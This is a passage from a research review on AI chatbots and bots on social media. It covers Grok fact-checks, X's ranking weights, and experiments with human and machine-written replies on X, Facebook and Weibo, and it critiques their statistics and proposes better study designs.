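### What readers do with a verdict

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they learned it came from Grok, but not when they learned it came from Perplexity.

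For someone studying X, the relevant results are those in which the bot was named, because Grok's name appears above everything it posts. Readers on X are also less evenly mixed politically than a survey sample. According to Rand, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. An average over both parties could therefore misstate the effect on the people who ask the bot.

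The partisan response seems specific to Grok, since other experiments found that people accept fact-checks from AI in general. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved truth discernment when participants knew AI had been involved. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw a simulated feed with posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Labels attributed to AI reduced engagement with the false posts more than labels attributed to independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect.

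Hegemann found a small effect across all types of label, with engagement with misleading posts falling by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%. That starting level is far higher than on any real network, partly because the analysis left out people who never engaged with a post. She also tested labels attached to posts, which readers can hardly miss, rather than replies further down a thread.

An older experiment got a much worse result. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks written by people, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could click to see ChatGPT's. Participants who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from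 false ones, and their discernment was 4.5 points lower (95% confidence interval from 10 points lower to 0.9 points higher). Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

This failure occurred even though ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, called 4 of them false and said it was unsure about the other 13. The human fact-checks helped mainly by confirming true headlines, which raised belief in them by 15.6 points, and they barely changed belief in false ones.

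Some of ChatGPT's answers made participants' beliefs less accurate. Belief fell by 12.75 points for the true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by 9.12 points for the false headlines it was unsure about. The first estimate comes from four headlines and the second from two, so other stories might give quite different figures. Participants also knew when ChatGPT had written a fact-check but weren't told who had written the human ones, so the comparison between the two doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

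ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, so we can infer little about current models from its error rates. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a checker can catch nearly all false stories without leaving readers any better off.

### How errors and the mix of posts change the result

Whether a fact-checking bot helps depends on which posts it gets wrong and how many of the posts people ask about are true, as well as on its overall accuracy.

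Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verdict of "true" makes 10 more readers in every 100 believe a post, and a verdict of "false" makes 10 fewer believe it. Let T be the share of checked posts that are true, a the share of true posts the bot calls false, and b the share of false posts it calls true. Then:

change in correct judgements = 10 × [T × (1 − 2a) + (1 − T) × (1 − 2b)]

The 2 appears because each mistake loses the benefit of a correct verdict and also pushes readers toward the wrong judgement. The last three columns of the table show the change in correct judgements, in percentage points, for different shares of true posts.

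| Checker | Errors on true posts | Errors on false posts | 20% true | 50% true | 80% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 20% | 20% | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 5% | +7.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| Very suspicious | 70% | 5% | +6.4 | +2.5 | −1.4 |

The very suspicious checker beats the balanced one when most posts are false but does harm when most are true. A test on known hoaxes would therefore make it look excellent.

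Wack and Warren's data give some idea of the real mix of verdicts. Grok judged 51.4% of posts true among the 19,042 on which it gave a clear verdict. Counting every request lowers this to 46.9%, which suggests that the posts people asked about most often were more likely to be judged false. Researchers should count requests when studying what askers see, and count each post once when studying the posts themselves.

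These shares are based on Grok's own verdicts, so its errors affect them. If Grok misjudges 20% of true posts and 20% of false ones, the real share of true posts is about 52%. If it misjudges 30% of true posts and only 5% of false ones, the real share is about 71%. Grok must call posts true more readily than the lower two checkers in the table, because neither could call 51.4% of posts true with any mix of true and false posts.

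The example also assumes that all verdicts are equally persuasive, but DeVerna and colleagues' results make this doubtful. Readers already disbelieved many of the false headlines, so a correct "false" verdict could change fewer minds. Suppose such a verdict moves only 4 readers in 100, while every other verdict moves 12. With equal numbers of true and false posts, the balanced checker now improves judgements by 4.0 points, but the very suspicious one worsens them by 0.8 points, even though it is right about 62.5% of the posts.

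This calculation should also include uncertain answers. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the posts it answered about. These answers do harm if readers take "unclear" as a sign that a false post might be true, as they seem to have done with ChatGPT's fact-checks, but help if they make readers more careful about a post that is partly misleading. Researchers should therefore report the change in belief separately for each combination of truth and verdict.

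### Citing Grok to correct someone

Some people tag Grok to win an argument rather than to check a fact. In *‘Grok, is this true?’*, Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos (2026) analysed 525 replies that tagged Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and politicians before the May 2025 election. They concluded that users mainly treated Grok as a rhetorical resource. One common use was what they call "argumentation by proxy", though nearly half of the replies had no clear tone or intention.

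People who correct others on X by invoking Grok may receive fewer personal attacks than people who write the correction themselves. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote in their own words with 50 that invoked Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the people who used their own words had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of those who invoked Grok.

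The way Caramancion selected the replies could explain part of this large difference. He counted a reply as a Grok correction even if it only asked Grok whether a claim was true, and a question is less provoking than a contradiction. He also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok's own answer may have counted as that reply, in which case some Grok corrections might have had no human replies. People who argue in their own words may also be ruder than people who call on Grok, or may join threads where people are already angrier.

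A survey experiment could remove these differences by showing everyone the same correction. One group would see it as a user's own words, another as a user quoting Grok, and a third as Grok's direct answer. Participants would write a response and say whether they still believed the post. The question about belief matters because Caramancion's study didn't measure whether citing Grok convinces anyone, and a correction may avoid angering people without changing their minds.

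### From a survey to a live thread

Every participant in a survey sees the verdict, but the median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had only 44 impressions (times it appeared on a screen). Suppose the balanced checker above answers a question under a post with 20,000 viewers. If 44 people read the answer and the share of them who judge the post correctly rises by 6 percentage points, about 2.6 more people will judge it correctly. Averaged over all 20,000 viewers, the gain is about 0.013 points, roughly one five-hundredth of the survey effect.

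This estimate is too low for the most popular answers, because a median doesn't reflect the few that reach large audiences. A widely shared post may also attract hundreds of requests, each with its own answer. Researchers can't add up the impressions, because the same person may see several of those answers, but they can ask participants whether they saw any. They should also sample real answers for their surveys, including wrong ones, in proportion to impressions, so that the most viewed answers carry the most weight.

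Timing also limits the effect. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median request to verify a post came 6.03 hours after the post appeared. Many of the post's viewers had probably moved on by then, so even a bot that answers in a minute would not reach them.

The person who asks for a fact-check is the one most certain to read it, but may not respond as a survey participant would. Askers have chosen to check a particular post, and some only want support in an argument. DeVerna and colleagues' experiment shows how to account for this choice. People who clicked to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were far more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't click, but the two groups may have already differed. The fair comparison is between everyone who was given the option to click and everyone who wasn't, and discernment differed by only 0.27 points between those groups.

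It is also unclear how many people rely on the bots regularly. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users in their sample of 169,137 exchanges asked Grok only once, but Renault and colleagues' figures imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots over several months. Someone who asked Grok ten times could easily appear in the sample once, so the real share of one-time users is probably lower. Following a fixed group of users over time would give a better answer and show whether repeated fact-checks affect their trust in posts they never ask about.

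Where a platform displays a verdict can matter more than how persuasive the verdict is. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested AI-written Community Notes on X, which appear directly under a post once enough raters approve them. If a note with the same 6-point effect on its readers appeared under the post with 20,000 viewers, and a quarter of them read it, the average gain across all viewers would be 1.5 points, more than a hundred times that of the typical Grok reply.

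## Measuring spread by placing replies under live posts

Replies can change how far a post travels as well as what its readers believe. Survey experiments usually study this by asking people how willing they would be to share a post, as Lu and colleagues did with their misleading bots. But people don't always do what they say they would. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) raise this objection to surveys about civil behaviour online in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. It applies to sharing too, because very few people who see a post interact with it. In the no-comment arm of Donati and Song's Facebook experiment, there was about one reaction, comment or share for every 5,000 people reached. A reply could therefore lower the average willingness to share in a survey even if it only changed the answers of people who would never have shared the post.

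Reposts are actual behaviour, but they don't show how many people saw the post. That number, the post's reach, is usually measured in views, and the two are linked:

reposts = views × reposts per view

Suppose a post without replies gets 10,000 views and 1% of them lead to a repost, which makes 100 reposts. A critical reply puts some readers off, and the rate falls to 0.8%. But the argument under the post also leads the platform to show it to more people, so views rise to 13,000 and the post gets 104 reposts. A survey could correctly find that the reply makes people a fifth less willing to share the post, even though the reply made the post spread slightly further.

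Replies can affect a post's spread through readers' choices and through the ranking system. Researchers can only partly separate these effects by recording both views and reposts, because when the ranking system shows a post to more people, it also changes who sees it, and strangers may repost less often than followers.

### How X's ranking treats replies

X is the only major network that publishes parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts found elsewhere, and a model based on Grok ranks them all, according to xAI's *X algorithm* (2026). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, the model predicts about sixty things for each viewer and post, such as how likely the viewer is to like, reply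 to or report the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

Suppose the model predicts a 4% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 0.5% chance that they will reply. These two predictions add 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.045 to the post's score. If a livelier argument raised the predicted chance of a reply to 1%, the sum would be 0.070. But if it also raised the predicted chance of a report by just one in 10,000, the score would lose 0.023, leaving a sum of 0.047. An argument under a post could therefore help or hurt its ranking, depending on whether it leads people to reply or to report the post.

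The formula uses predictions about each viewer and doesn't count the replies a post already has, so the weights don't mean that one reply is worth ten likes. Replies have a larger weight partly because they are rarer than likes, so their predicted probabilities are smaller.

An actual reply must therefore affect the ranking less directly. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* explains that the model learned in training that posts with many likes, replies or reposts may interest other people. New replies could influence later versions of the model, although this might help similar future posts more than the post they appeared under. A reply can also show up in the feeds of people who follow its writer, where the system multiplies its score by 0.75. A bot without followers can't spread a post this way, but a popular user who answers the bot can.

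Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, told users in August 2026 that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that X had responded a month earlier by favouring friends' posts that a user was likely to reply to, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code, the change raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other.

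An experiment from before that change may give a different result if repeated now. The differences from earlier years are even larger. In the first weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost, and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes. Anyone running a live study should therefore save the current code along with the data.

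Researchers can use X's feed code to decide what to test, but not to determine how large an effect will be. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the version X released in early 2026 was "redacted", and nobody outside the company can rerun the feed with and without a given reply.

### How the Facebook experiment worked

Donati and Song removed most of the influence of ranking to measure readers' choices. They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and showed its message as Facebook advertisements.

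To get real comments, they first advertised posts on five racial justice issues to about 135,000 people in January and February 2025. They collected some 1,500 comments, most of them hostile. They then chose 12 copies of a post about environmental justice, all with the same picture, text and link. Page owners on Facebook can hide comments, so the team could decide which ones people saw. Three copies showed two supportive comments, three showed two opposing ones, three showed one of each, and three showed none.

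The team also kept the share and reaction counts similar by starting every copy of the post with 12 shares and roughly 60 to 80 reactions. The comment counter showed 20, 30 or 40 on the copies with comments and was at or near zero on the others. A person who opened the thread saw only two comments, so the arms with comments combine the effect of those two comments with that of a counter suggesting a much longer discussion.

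For the main experiment, in March and April 2025, the team grouped ZIP codes into 18 clusters with similar voting records and racial composition. Within each cluster, Facebook's testing tool randomly divided users among the four arms. The resulting 72 advertisements reached 1,054,015 people. At about $150 per advertisement, the main campaign cost around $10,800, or about a cent per person.

Randomly dividing the users was not enough, because advertising systems use early responses to decide who sees an advertisement next. If the copy with opposing comments had attracted clicks from older men, Facebook might have started showing it to more older men, and the arms would no longer have been comparable. The team therefore gave each arm the same budget, started all the advertisements together and set Facebook to reach as many people as possible rather than those likely to respond. It also spent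 enough to reach nearly everyone in each cluster. It aimed to show each person the post once, and the average was 1.12 times.

The team hid new comments to prevent spillover, so the experiment measured the effect of a fixed thread, not of the discussion an opposing comment might have started.

### What the comments changed

The table shows the share of people who took each action when there were no comments, and the change in percentage points in the other arms. Interactions are reactions, comments and shares combined.

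| Action | No comments | Supportive | Mixed | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding the post | 0.254% | +0.049 | +0.049 | +0.048 |
| Interactions | 0.020% | −0.003 | +0.002 | +0.009 |
| Clicking the link | 0.228% | +0.003 | +0.012 | +0.034 |

Expansions rose by almost the same amount in all three arms with comments, which is a useful check on the experiment. The comments' stance was still hidden at that point, so a difference between these arms would have suggested that Facebook was showing them to different kinds of people.

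Opposing comments increased link clicks by 15%. They also produced the 43% rise in interactions, but that figure is based on very few actions. Each arm reached about 264,000 people, so the rates imply roughly 53 interactions without comments and 76 with opposing ones. This difference was statistically significant in the main analysis (p < 0.05). The team also used a stricter method that accounts for the small number of advertisements. Under that method, the difference between opposing and supportive comments remained significant at the 5% level for both interactions and clicks, but the team does not list the comparison with no comments among the results that remained significant.

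The experiment shows even less about sharing. In the earlier campaign that collected comments, people made about 12,000 reactions, 1,500 comments and 650 shares, so shares were less than 5% of the total. With the same mix, the main experiment would have had only two to four shares in each arm, too few for the team to tell whether opposing comments had doubled sharing or stopped it. The 43% is therefore an effect on engagement, and most of it probably came from people clicking a reaction button.

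Most of the additional interactions supported the post. In a separate analysis, opposing comments raised total interactions by 0.0082 points and supportive interactions by 0.0075 points. Seeing an attack may have made people who agreed with the post want to defend it. However, the effects of opposing comments were clearest in conservative areas, where one might expect fewer defenders. The team had totals for each advertisement but no records of individual users, so it couldn't tell who was responding.

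Toxicity doesn't seem to explain the effect, because the comments in all three arms had similar average toxicity scores. But every post took a progressive position, so every opposing comment was also conservative. Repeating the experiment with a conservative post would show whether people were responding to disagreement or to conservative opinions.

In the companion survey experiment with 3,868 participants, comments of either kind made people look at the posts for about 40% longer. Opposing comments reduced the share of people willing to donate lottery winnings to Color of Change by 5.3 percentage points from 73%, a relative fall of 7.2%. They also reduced the average amount promised by about 10%.

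### Using the method for synthetic replies

The Facebook experiment used only human comments, but the same method could test machine-written replies. One arm could show opposing comments written by people, and another could show matched comments written by a model. A third arm could show the model-written comments with a label.

The researchers would need accounts to post the machine-written comments. Creating accounts for invented people would repeat one of the worst features of the r/ChangeMyView experiment. The researchers could instead recruit volunteers who already disagree with the post, offer them several model-written comments and ask them to post one they agree with. These replies would be AI-assisted, and they would not mislead readers about the volunteer's opinion. An openly automated account could post the comments in the labelled arm.

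The check on expansions would still work, because people can't see who wrote a comment before they open the thread. But the difference in effect between human and machine comments is probably smaller than the difference between opposing comments and no comments, and a million people were barely enough to detect that. Link clicks are a better main outcome than interactions because they were about eleven times as common. To learn about sharing, the researchers would need a post that people share much more often than this one.

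The team paid Facebook to show every version to the same number of people, so the method can't test whether replies make a ranking system promote a post. Testing that requires putting replies under ordinary posts and letting the platform distribute those posts.

### Machine-written replies to hateful posts

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) placed machine-written replies under live X posts in Poland in August and September 2023. Four times a day, their software searched for recent Polish posts about Ukrainian refugees, and a classifier picked out the hateful ones. The software then randomly assigned each hateful post to receive a reply or not. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters, with access to 23 articles the team had checked. A person reviewed each reply before an account that described itself as a bot posted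 it. The team compared 753 posts that received a reply with 729 that did not.

The study used only posts from the previous four hours, because a reply to an older post may arrive too late. In the team's data, fewer than half of posts had received 80% of their eventual views within five hours, but four in five had done so within twelve hours.

The outcome was the number of likes a post gained after the reply divided by the number of views it gained. This is a measure of how readers responded and not of spread, because a post could get fewer likes per view while reaching more people. The team reported results for original posts and for hateful posts that were themselves replies, using two minimum numbers of new views:

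| Hateful posts included | Change in likes per view | p |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts, at least 10 new views | −23% | 0.027 |
| Original posts, at least 100 new views | −8% | 0.279 |
| Replies, at least 10 new views | +8% | 0.775 |
| Replies, at least 100 new views | −16% | 0.148 |

Only the first result was statistically significant, and it depends on the cutoff of ten views. The team mentions no registered plan that fixed this cutoff in advance, and says it evaluated cutoffs of both 10 and 100. Trying several versions of an analysis makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance. If there were no real effect, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. These four tests overlap, so the chance here is somewhat lower.

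The p-value of 0.027 also appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a fall in engagement as evidence. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.054. The team reports a second p-value, 0.003, but its method overstates the certainty by treating the average for posts with replies as if it were known exactly.

Even a cut fixed in advance would have caused a problem, because it uses views that posts gained after the reply. If the reply affected those views, the cut would keep different kinds of posts in the two arms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each arm has 60 popular posts that get 4 likes per 100 views and 40 obscure posts that get 1. Without a reply, each obscure post gains 8 views and is excluded, so the control average is 4%. A reply brings each post 4 more views but doesn't change the rate of likes. Each obscure post in the treated arm therefore gains 12 views and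 is kept, which lowers that arm's average to 2.8%. Replies would appear to cut engagement by 30% when they had no effect on it.

Filtering posts by their views before the reply would avoid this, since the reply can't change those views. The researchers could also report results for all posts, comparing total likes and total views.

The reviewers introduced another difference between the arms. They rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 generated, 238 because the post wasn't actually hateful. They removed such posts from the control arm too. But they rejected the other 168 because of the reply itself, and control posts had no replies to reject. Off-topic replies were often answers to posts with videos, pictures or links, so the treated arm probably lost more posts of that kind. The published numbers don't account for another 123 generated replies. The team could have avoided the difference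 between the arms by generating and reviewing a reply for every post before randomising.

The arms may have differed in other ways, judging by their view counts. Among original posts that passed the ten-view cut, the top quarter each gained at least about 1,700 views in the control arm and at least about 600 in the treated arm. If the replies caused this gap, they reduced reach far more than they reduced likes per view, which seems unlikely for replies from an account with no followers. The median posts were much closer, at 88 and 78 views, and the most viewed post was in the treated arm. The team didn't test whether the difference in views could be due to chance.

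### When a reply starts an argument

Podolak and colleagues also found that people replied more to posts that the bot had answered. For original posts with at least ten new views, the rate rose from 0.32 to 0.81 replies per 100 views, not counting the bot's own. The team thinks many of these replies may have come from the post's author or people already following the discussion.

Under X's current weights, a bot's critical reply could make the hateful post it criticizes rank higher. Suppose the model's predictions changed by as much as these rates did. The fall in likes from 3.46 to 2.66 per 100 views would lower the post's score by 0.004, but the additional replies would raise it by about 0.025.

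This calculation is only an illustration, because X used different weights in 2023 and the cut at ten views also affects the figures. For posts with at least 100 new views, the same calculation gives a much smaller rise of about 0.003, and neither of the changes behind it was significant in the standard test. The calculation still shows why likes per view is an inadequate measure of whether a reply limits spread. Anyone repeating the experiment should make views and reposts the main outcomes.

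### The counterspeech that backfired

Bär and colleagues ran a larger experiment on X in June and July 2024. They randomly assigned 2,664 users who had posted hateful content to one of five arms. One arm received no reply. Two received a standard message that people had written in advance, which either encouraged empathy or warned about the consequences of posting hate speech. The other two received a reply that Llama 3 70B had written for each post, using one of the same two strategies. All the replies came from human-controlled accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

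The team followed the users for two weeks and measured whether they deleted the post, how many hateful posts they wrote afterwards and how toxic their language was. These outcomes concern the person who wrote the hateful post, while those in the Polish experiment concern readers.

The standard warning worked best, reducing later hateful posts by 1.03 from an average of about 9. Users who received a machine-written warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the standard warning. Machine-written appeals to empathy raised toxicity by 2.8 percentage points more than standard ones did.

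These results are weaker evidence of backfiring than the paper's title suggests, because both comparisons are between machine-written replies and standard ones. Compared with no reply, the only significant harmful effect of machine-written replies was that users who received an appeal to empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post. But the standard appeal reduced deletions by almost as much (2.62 points, p = 0.055), so the harm may have come from appealing to empathy rather than from using machine-written text.

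The main analysis included 18 comparisons, and about one should fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. Four did, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The team registered its plan in advance, so it is less likely to have selected these results, but none of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of machine authorship and tailoring, because all the machine-written replies addressed the particular post and none of the human ones did. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them. Adding an arm with tailored replies written by people would help test this.

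Deletion is the outcome closest to spread, since nobody can repost a deleted post, but its effect on spread depends on when it happens. The team checked for deletions after two weeks, and most posts in the Polish data had received most of their views within twelve hours. If users took a day to delete their posts, a three-percentage-point change in the deletion rate would hardly affect how many people saw them.

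Both experiments used models that are now far out of date and took place before X introduced its current ranking. Newer models write better replies, but better replies may not do more to reduce a post's spread. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments. Paid raters found the replies more persuasive when the model had the conversation and the user's earlier comments, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. A field test is still needed to show whether the better replies change how people behave or how far a post spreads. The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView in 2024 and 2025 took place on a live platform, but it counted changed opinions, not reposts.

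### Bots in the first moments of a post

Replies may matter most when a post is new, and real bots act early. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, by Chengcheng Shao and colleagues, analysed 13.6 million tweets from 2016 and 2017 that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites. Likely bots were especially common among accounts that shared one of the 1,000 most viral stories within seconds of its first appearance.

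The study separately examined tweets that linked to these stories and mentioned or replied to another user. The most bot-like accounts addressed users with more followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim about illegal voting. Shao and colleagues suggest that the accounts' operators hoped influential people would pass the stories on.

The study found that most of the unreliable articles spread through original tweets and retweets, with few shared in replies. It didn't report whether the tweets aimed at influential users came early. These findings therefore don't show that early replies to influential accounts make stories go viral, although people often combine them into that claim.

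Looking only at viral stories also makes it impossible to tell whether early bots helped, so a study would need to include stories that failed. Suppose bots shared 60% of the viral stories in their first minute. If they also shared 60% of the stories that nobody noticed, their early activity would not predict success. Even if bots had shared fewer of the failed stories, that would not prove the bots helped. Operators might have picked stories that were going to do well anyway, or the websites with the most bots might also have had the most loyal readers.

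The study's other evidence has similar problems. People's tweets about a story increased faster than bots' tweets did. Bots may have triggered the human sharing, but an exciting story could also have attracted both. When the team removed likely bots from its map of retweets, most of the unreliable articles disappeared. This calculation assumes that nobody who saw an article through a bot would have found it any other way.

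Comparing posts within the same conversation removes some of these differences. *@GrokSet* (2026) did this and found that Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. These figures describe the attention Grok's own replies get, not their effect on the post above them. They also come from a model of the logarithm of likes plus one, which makes the percentages hard to interpret when counts are low. If a typical reply went from 0.2 likes to 0.1, likes plus one would fall by 8.3%, but the number of likes would halve. Grok also usually posts late in a thread and at someone's request, either of which could reduce the attention it gets.

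### Randomising early replies

An experiment could test the effect of early replies directly. Researchers would recruit authors, including some with large followings, who agree to let an automated account sometimes reply to their posts. When an author publishes a post, the software would record its views and reposts and write a reply. After a person approved the reply, the software would randomly choose whether to post it immediately, post it six hours later or not post it. Because approval comes before the random choice, all three groups would contain the same kinds of posts.

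The software would record views, reposts and replies at fixed times, such as one hour, one day and one week after publication. If an author deletes a post, researchers should keep its last recorded numbers, since dropping deleted posts could make the arms less comparable. An argument under one post may bring attention to the author's next one. To limit this, researchers could leave several days between an author's posts in the study, or assign each author to a single arm.

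To separate readers' choices from ranking, the researchers could use a browser extension to show the same replies to other participants, which wouldn't affect how X ranks the post. If the replies changed reposts per view by similar amounts in both experiments, but changed total views only when they were public, the change in views would have come from how X distributed the post and from the people who answered.

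## Measuring how conversations change

A longer thread doesn't necessarily mean that people are talking to one another more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thread without a bot has ten replies, all by people answering other people. A similar thread with a bot has twelve: three by the bot, four by people answering the bot, and five by people answering one another. The thread with the bot has 20% more replies in total, but half as many between people.

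Researchers therefore need several measures of conversation, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | Replies by people after the machine's reply | Totals that include the machine's own replies |
| People answering people | Share of human replies that address another person | Replies placed under a bot's comment but meant for someone else |
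| Length | Words per human reply | Text that people pasted from a model |
| Tone | Share of human replies that are hostile or supportive | Sarcasm and quoted insults, which software often misreads |
| Variety of wording | How much different people's replies resemble one another | Differences in length, since longer texts repeat more words |
| Return visits | Whether the same people come back over days or weeks | People who come back only to play with the bot |
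| Bot accusations | How often people call another participant a machine | Accusations that are correct, and forum rules that forbid them |

### Posts that CommentRobot answered

CommentRobot, Weibo's openly automated commenter, answers some of the users who tag it. In January 2024 it lacked the capacity to answer everyone and left about 60% of the posts that tagged it unanswered. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) used those posts as a comparison group.

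The study's data cover over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users, and the main analysis uses the first post in which each user tagged the bot. The press release *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

The bot was roughly 35 percentage points more likely to answer a post that simply asked for a comment than one that asked it a question, and it tended to answer less active users more often. The team adjusted for these differences. Among users who had tagged the bot in several posts, an author's answered posts also got about a third more comments than the same author's unanswered ones, so the result doesn't just reflect which authors the bot answered.

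The bot also doesn't seem to have joined posts that were already busy. It commented after 68 seconds on average, and the effect was nearly as large when the team kept only the answered posts on which the bot had commented first. The rise in comments was just as large in February and early March, so novelty doesn't explain it either.

The press release doesn't mention whether the 23% includes the bot's own comment, but the effect seems too small to include it. Gao and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the number of comments, presumably after adding one, because zero has no logarithm. The measured effect was about 0.23 on that scale, where one more comment adds 0.69 to a post with none, 0.41 to a post with one, and 0.22 to a post with three.

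In the two months before the study, posts averaged 2.7 comments among users who had never interacted with the bot and 4.4 among those who had. A few popular posts pull such averages up, so most posts probably had fewer. Counting the bot's own comment would therefore probably have added more than 0.23, even if no person had responded to it. Either the team left that comment out or the bot discouraged people from commenting. CommentRobot can't like posts, so the rise in likes came from people, which makes the second explanation unlikely.

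Even a count of human comments may include post authors thanking the bot. Lysyakov says in the press release that the extra engagement was often with other people rather than the bot, which is encouraging. A repeat of the study should count the post author's comments separately from everyone else's.

The estimate for likes is much less certain than the one for comments. When the team analysed raw counts instead of logarithms, two standard models gave increases of 29% and 40% for comments, but 161% and 85% for likes. Very popular posts weigh more heavily in raw counts, so the estimate depends on whether we measure the effect on the typical post or on the total number of likes.

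### Using the bot's workload as an instrument

Statistical adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded, so the team also used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes a post's chance of getting a bot comment but has no other connection to how many human comments the post gets.

One of the team's instruments was the number of other posts that tagged the bot at about the same time. When many people tag it within a minute, each has a lower chance of an answer, just as callers are less likely to get through to a busy helpline. Two similar posts can therefore fare differently because of what strangers happened to be doing. The method compares posts from busy and quiet moments:

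effect of a bot comment = difference in comments between busy and quiet moments ÷ difference in the chance of a bot comment

This works only if the number of competing requests has no effect on a post's comments except through the bot. That assumption would fail if posts also competed for readers at busy moments, or if a celebrity's post about the bot had just attracted many users. The team still found a positive effect after adjusting for the date, the hour and posts about the bot by popular accounts, but no adjustment can show that the assumption holds.

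Even a small violation can greatly distort the estimate, because the method divides the change in comments by a very small change in the chance of an answer. Ten more competing requests lowered a post's chance of an answer by only about 0.4 percentage points and were associated with about 1.1% fewer comments. Attributing that whole 1.1% to the few posts that missed out on an answer gives an estimate that a bot comment multiplies the number of comments about seventeenfold. If posts made at busy moments got 1% fewer comments for some other reason, nearly all of this effect would disappear.

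The other instrument was whether the user had dealt with the bot before, which raised the chance of an answer by 3.7 percentage points. This instrument is valid only if such users are no more popular than others. The team found no significant difference between the two groups' earlier comment counts, but the averages were the 4.4 and 2.7 mentioned above. Chance could explain that gap, but it is large enough to leave the assumption in doubt.

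The comparison within authors is therefore better evidence than the instruments. It suggests a moderate rise in comments, and a seventeenfold rise is hard to believe.

### What the comments were like

The team also ran an online experiment with 348 active Weibo users. Participants saw posts with no comment, a human comment or a bot comment, and rated how likely they were to like the post or comment on it. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports that ratings were higher with either kind of comment than with none, and did not differ significantly between human and bot comments. But with about 116 people in each group, the experiment would miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation about half the time. It also measured intentions, so it can't confirm the 23%.

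Participants' explanations show how a bot can start a conversation between people. One person who saw the bot suggest a breakfast wanted to ask the post's author whether it tasted good. Many others said they were willing to engage because the bot's comment was relevant.

CommentRobot's comments weren't always helpful. When a user wrote about soon lying in the grave, the bot answered "Good good good," according to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024). Cheng reports in *Victims of Weibo’s ‘offensive’ and ‘terrifying’ chatbot form coalition* that a group of users protesting against the bot reached 110,000. A cruel comment may lead other people to post sympathetic replies, which researchers would mistake for a success if they only counted comments. They should therefore measure the tone of the human comments that follow and check what people are reacting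 to.

### Whether people come back

*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* reports that authors who received a bot comment mainly went on to write more posts about the bot. The livelier threads didn't make them post more overall.

*When Influencers Delegate Replies* found that a different arrangement did bring people back. It studied a Weibo feature that lets a language model answer comments using an influencer's account. Each reply carries an "AI Agent" tag. In a survey of 300 people who saw an example, 83% understood that the AI had written it with little or no involvement from the influencer.

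The researchers compared users who had received an AI reply with users who had commented but not received one. Afterwards, the recipients commented on about 0.1 more of the influencer's posts per day, compared with an average of about 0.3. The effect faded after around two weeks. The AI didn't seem to reply more to particular kinds of users, and the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand. But the replies weren't assigned at random, so an unrecorded difference between the groups could still explain part of the effect.

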